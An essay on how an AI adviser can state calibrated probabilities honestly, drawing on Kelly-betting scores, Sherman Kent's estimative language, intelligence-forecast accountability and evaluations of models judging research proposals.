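> This stock is a strong buy. The earnings were excellent, and I see 10% upside within three months. This is a good time to take a large position.

An honest one might be:

> I lean slightly towards buying, but you'd lose very little by skipping it. I think there's about a 53% chance that the share rises 10% over the next three months, and a 47% chance that it falls 10%. If you invest $10,000, you'd make about $40 on average after costs, but your actual result would be a gain or loss of roughly $1,000. I wouldn't invest more than that, because my estimate is rough and the price may already reflect the good news. If trading costs you 0.6% or more, or you might need the money soon, I wouldn't buy.

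The client can see from the $40 that the trade may not be worth an afternoon's research, and they know from the 0.6% limit when the recommendation reverses.

The $10,000 is deliberately cautious. After costs, the stake under the Kelly rule would be $40,000, since a 10% fall in the share would then cost the client only about 4% of their savings. Halving that stake allows for errors in the estimate, and halving it again allows for the fact that a real share can fall by much more than 10%. If the client mistakenly believed the chance was 60%, they would borrow $80,000 and invest $180,000 under the same rule. Over repeated trades like this one, they would lose about 0.9% of their wealth per trade.

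### Scoring the client's wealth

A developer could test financial advice by simulating a client who bets more when the advice is stated more strongly. The client reads the advice, estimates the chance of success, q, and stakes 2q − 1 of their wealth on an even-money bet. The developer then scores the advice by how much the client's wealth grows.

This test rewards honesty. A win multiplies the client's wealth by 2q and a loss multiplies it by 2(1 − q), so average growth is

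> ln 2 + p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

where p is the true chance. Apart from the constant ln 2, this is the logarithmic score, so growth is highest when q equals p. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the same link to express a forecaster's errors as lost growth. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, makes forecasters bet against one another and ranks them by their bankrolls. In simulations of forecasts that change over time, this generally distinguished a correct model from an incorrect one better than average Brier or logarithmic scores did.

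Measuring returns on a fixed stake would not detect overstatement. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) measures the return from betting one dollar on each forecast, on the side to which the model gives a higher probability than the market price implies. If the price implies even odds, forecasts of 53% and 80% lead to the same one-dollar bet.

The next table shows the client's typical wealth after 100 bets, starting from $100,000. Half of the bets have a true 53% chance of winning, and the other half have a 60% chance. The last column is for a more cautious client who stakes half as much each time.

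| Advice | Stated chance at a true 53% | Stated chance at a true 60% | Full stakes | Half stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 53% | 60% | $299,000 | $227,000 |
| Same figure every time | 56.5% | 56.5% | $233,000 | $189,000 |
| Evasive | None, so no bet | None, so no bet | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Overstated | 60% | 70% | $59,000 | $288,000 |

When the client stakes the full Kelly amount, honest advice does best and overstated advice does worst. When the client stakes half that amount, overstated advice beats honest advice because the exaggeration cancels out the client's caution. The simulated client should therefore stake the full Kelly amount, even though most real investors should stake less. The assistant should recommend caution openly instead of hiding it in the probability.

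For real investments, the test should replace even odds with the market price and subtract trading costs. Grady and colleagues show that, before costs, a client's wealth grows only if the adviser's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, as measured by the logarithmic score. An adviser who says "55%" when the price already implies 55% has given the client no reason to trade. Luck also obscures the results of real bets with such small edges, so simulated bets with known odds are the better place to start.

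## What would honest advice on uncertain bets look like in strategy?

Governments, companies and research funders rarely face the same strategic choice twice, and they may wait years to learn how it turned out, so an adviser's overstatement is hard to catch. An honest adviser makes overstatement easier to catch by stating a probability in advance and giving the best case for the other option. The adviser should also say what evidence would change the recommendation and suggest a cheap first step that could produce it.

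Suppose an adviser tells a manufacturer that selling abroad has an 80% chance of beating expansion at home, when the evidence supports only 55%. If the firm goes abroad and does badly, someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should now be about 69% sure that 55% was the better one. If the firm does well, they should be 59% sure that 80% was better, so an adviser who had honestly said 55% would look slightly timid. It would take about 23 such decisions to show from results alone that the claimed 80% is really 55%. A board that makes one a year would need more than two decades, and it would never see what the rejected plans would have earned.

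Memory makes the problem worse. Tetlock and Mellers point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that people who know how an event turned out tend to exaggerate how clearly they saw it coming. People may not remember what the adviser claimed unless someone wrote the probability down beforehand.

### What does "probable" mean?

Intelligence analysts have argued about how to express uncertainty since the early Cold War. In March 1951, the board that oversaw America's National Intelligence Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked one of its members, Sherman Kent, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording,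 and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The phrase had therefore hidden a disagreement among its own writers. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes how he and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to prevent this by giving five phrases fixed meanings:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
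| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent's scale is too coarse for a small edge, since 45% and 55% both count as "chances about even". One of the synonyms he accepted, "chances a little better", would convey that edge. He grouped "we believe" with "probable", so a reader who had learned his scale would take it to mean about 75%.

Kent and Foster started with 11 phrases but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. That is a reasonable objection to "55%" too. If an adviser's estimate could easily be off by ten points, "somewhere between 45% and 65%, and I lean towards yes" is more honest than "55%".

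Kent also wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds an analyst could not estimate, and to ban "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that such expressions conveyed a useful flavour. Kent thought they implied odds for which the writer had no evidence. But he admitted that many readers were poets too and might miss a precise writer's meaning.

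Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and according to an editor's note on the CIA's copy of his essay, his efforts to quantify these judgements did not prevail. A survey by his colleague Wark, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

### How blame makes forecasts vague

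Tetlock and Mellers argue that intelligence agencies have a motive to stay vague. Critics blamed them for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency under such pressure can easily become quicker to raise the alarm after a missed threat and slower after a false alarm, without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

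Suppose an agency scores countries for signs of instability. Stable countries average 0 and unstable ones 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the agency issues a warning whenever the score is above 1, it catches 50% of the unstable countries and wrongly flags about 16% of the stable ones. After a scandal over a missed revolution, it lowers the threshold to 0. It then catches 84% of the unstable countries but wrongly flags half of the stable ones. If the two groups are the same size, the agency is right 67% of the time with either threshold. A developer who retrains an assistant after each embarrassing answer could likewise make it alternate between overstating and hedging without improving its judgement.

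An agency can also protect itself by writing forecasts that nobody can prove wrong. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical example, a forecast that North Korea will "quite likely" keep making threats, but that a change of leader raises the possibility of sharp shifts towards either confrontation or conciliation. Almost any event would fit this forecast. It is evasive in the same way as the supplier advice, but harder to recognise because it sounds well informed. Officials sometimes overstate their certainty instead, as when the CIA's director, George Tenet, assured the White House that the case on Iraq's weapons was a "slam dunk".

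The agencies also objected that numbers imply more rigour than the analysis has. Tetlock and Mellers reply that "quite possible" might mean one in ten or seven in ten, and that an analyst who means such a wide range should say so. Another objection was that unique events have no probabilities. Tetlock and Mellers take this one more seriously, because no single result can refute an estimate other than 0% or 100%. But an agency can still check an analyst's calibration across many unrelated events, such as coups and elections.

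Kent would still call some events "possible" without giving odds. That may suit a warning, but not a recommendation. If the manufacturer would gain as much from succeeding abroad as it would lose from failing, an adviser who recommends going is already implying that the chance of success is above 50%, and may as well say how far above.

### Should advisers answer for accuracy or for process?

Standards that the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 were mostly about how analysts should work. Analysts had to describe their sources, express uncertainty properly, consider alternatives and argue logically. Only one of the eight standards was about being right. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for judging analysts by their process and the case for judging them by their accuracy.

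The main argument for judging analysts by their process rather than their results is that they cannot control events. If their careers depend on results, they may copy the consensus, because nobody can fire everyone who shared it, or insist that a failed forecast was only early. They may also manipulate the measure. Managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, changed the timing of shipments to produce those rises. Analysts could similarly improve their accuracy scores by choosing easier questions.

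However, procedures can turn into rituals, and analysts may spend their effort on looking rigorous. Scoring accuracy also protects dissenters, who can point to their record if a supervisor dismisses an unpopular forecast as badly argued. The later tournament by Chang and colleagues supports scoring accuracy, since people accountable for it forecast best. But those forecasters had regular feedback, which a government planning for the next ten years does not get.

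Judging strategic advice on both its results and how it was produced seems best. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar approach in finance, where traders earn more for larger profits but can lose their jobs for breaking the firm's risk limits, even if doing so made money. An organisation could likewise reward advisers for accurate forecasts, but only if their advice also included the strongest case against the recommendation.

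Scoring analysts on accuracy also discourages well-meant exaggeration. An analyst who fears a nuclear attack may inflate its probability so that politicians act, and later defend this as the right mistake to make. But acting on a 1% chance makes sense if missing an attack would be more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the analyst can report 1% and still firmly recommend action. Politicians can then openly debate how much worse a missed attack would be.

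A neutral score penalises underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Tetlock and Mellers cite research showing that people tend to be overconfident about subjects they know little about and underconfident about those they know well. Telling advisers to be more cautious would therefore improve their forecasts on unfamiliar subjects but worsen them on familiar ones.

### Can models pick the better research project?

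Research planners often have to choose between projects long before anyone knows which will be more useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could do this for AI safety research. They used a model to write 135 project proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

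Baig and colleagues used these scores to build a test of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the worst, chose it 41% of the time. The estimate for other experienced researchers was 77%.

Baig and colleagues had already removed the close calls. Before discussion, researchers' preferences between proposals written for the same question matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. After discussion, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time, but those held with medium or weak confidence matched only 42% and 46% of the time, no better than chance. When experts cannot agree on which of two projects is better, an adviser has little basis for claiming that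 one is more than very slightly better.

Even the best model's 60% may overstate its skill. If all 19 models had guessed at random on the 92 pairs, the highest score would typically have been about 60%. The models averaged 52%, and their scores varied about as much as random guesses would. Models often make the same mistakes, which would reduce this variation, so there may be real differences between them that the test is too small to show. Fable 5 showed some sign of skill, scoring 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at the highest. But small changes to the set-up also affected scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own.

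An honest recommendation from a model with this record could put the chance that experienced researchers would agree with its choice at about 55%, and perhaps 60% at most. A higher figure for a particular pair would be justified only if the model's more confident choices had proved right more often. The chance that the model has picked the more useful project is lower, since the researchers can be wrong. If they pick the more useful project 70% of the time, and the model's disagreements with them are unrelated to their mistakes, a model that matches them 60% of the time picks the more useful project only 54% of the time.

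The wording and layout of a request can easily outweigh a slight edge. Reversing the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A company that asks an assistant to compare two plans should therefore try both orders and check whether the assistant favours the plan that fits the brief more neatly.

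The test is a limited measure of what models or people could do with more effort. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models wrote little and could not search the web. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the final answer key.

Models have done much better when they could learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The models differ, and the tasks are not directly comparable because the problems here were already chosen. Still, the contrast suggests that an assistant may deserve more trust when it recommends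 the next experiment than when it recommends a whole research programme.

### Advice for a decision that comes once

Suppose the manufacturer has $5 million to invest and asks an assistant whether to start selling abroad or expand at home. An honest answer might be:

> I lean towards selling abroad, but I wouldn't commit the $5 million yet. I think there's about a 55% chance that it beats expanding at home over five years, though I'm basing that on few similar cases. The best argument against it is that the largest local producer could cut its prices as soon as you arrive, and you'd have no loyal customers there. I'd first spend about $200,000 on a six-month pilot through a distributor. I'd go ahead if at least three of the ten biggest retailers reorder, and expand at home otherwise.

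The opposing case is specific enough for the firm to check, for example by finding out what the local producer did when the last competitor arrived. Setting the number of reorders in advance makes it harder for the firm, or the assistant, to call a disappointing pilot encouraging.

The pilot is worth its price under plausible assumptions. Suppose going abroad would leave the firm $4 million better off than staying at home if it is the right choice, and $4 million worse off if it is the wrong one. With a 55% chance of being right, going abroad immediately would gain an average of $400,000. Suppose also that enough retailers would reorder in 80% of the cases where going abroad is right, and in 30% of those where it is wrong. A successful pilot would then raise the chance that going abroad is right to 77%, and a failed one would lower it to 26%. If the firm goes abroad only after a successful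 pilot, it gains an average of about $1 million after paying for the pilot. The pilot would be a mistake only if waiting six months cost more than about $600,000.

As with the packaging firm's trial order, overstating the chance of success would make the pilot look less valuable. If the assistant said "80%", the pilot would look worthless, because the chance would still be 53% after a failed pilot and the firm would go abroad whatever the result.

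### Testing advice before the final result

Nobody can score the five-year forecast for five years, but testers can check the assistant's other claims much sooner. They could ask the assistant how likely the retailers are to reorder, whether the local producer will cut its prices by 10% within a year, and how each result would change the recommendation.

A tester could spot some overstatement immediately. If the assistant puts the chance of success abroad at 77% after a good pilot and 26% after a bad one, its overall estimate must lie between those figures, so it cannot be 80%. With a 58% chance of a good pilot, the overall estimate should be about 55%. Six months later, the tester can tell the assistant how the pilot went and check whether it moves its estimate to the figure it gave for that result.

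A tester can then score the short-term forecasts like any others. By the usual sample-size formula, it takes about 180 independent forecasts to show that events an assistant calls 65% likely happen 55% of the time. Six forecasts from each of 30 recommendations would give 180, but forecasts about the same market tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the tester would need about 60 recommendations with six forecasts each.

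Tetlock and Mellers list several ways in which such scores can mislead, and a careful tester can avoid some of them:

- **Deadlines.** An expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years, but not within five, was wrong about the timing and still closer than most. Asking for a probability by each of several dates gives credit for this.
- **Advice that changes the outcome.** If the firm prepares for a price war, the local producer may decide not to start one. The tester should ask what would happen if the firm did nothing, or ask about events it cannot influence.
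- **Easy questions.** The tester should choose the questions, and compare the assistant with a simple rule such as "nothing will change", which experts often struggle to beat in stable times.

An assistant that forecasts well over six months may still forecast poorly over five years, because distant events are usually harder to predict. It could also forecast every reorder and price cut well and still draw too strong a conclusion from them. Testers should therefore keep the long-term forecasts and score them when they come due.

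Advice on research planning is quicker to test. A tester could ask an assistant to choose between two small experiments and state the probability that its choice will produce the better result, then run both experiments. The manufacturer can't try both of its options, because it can spend its $5 million only once.
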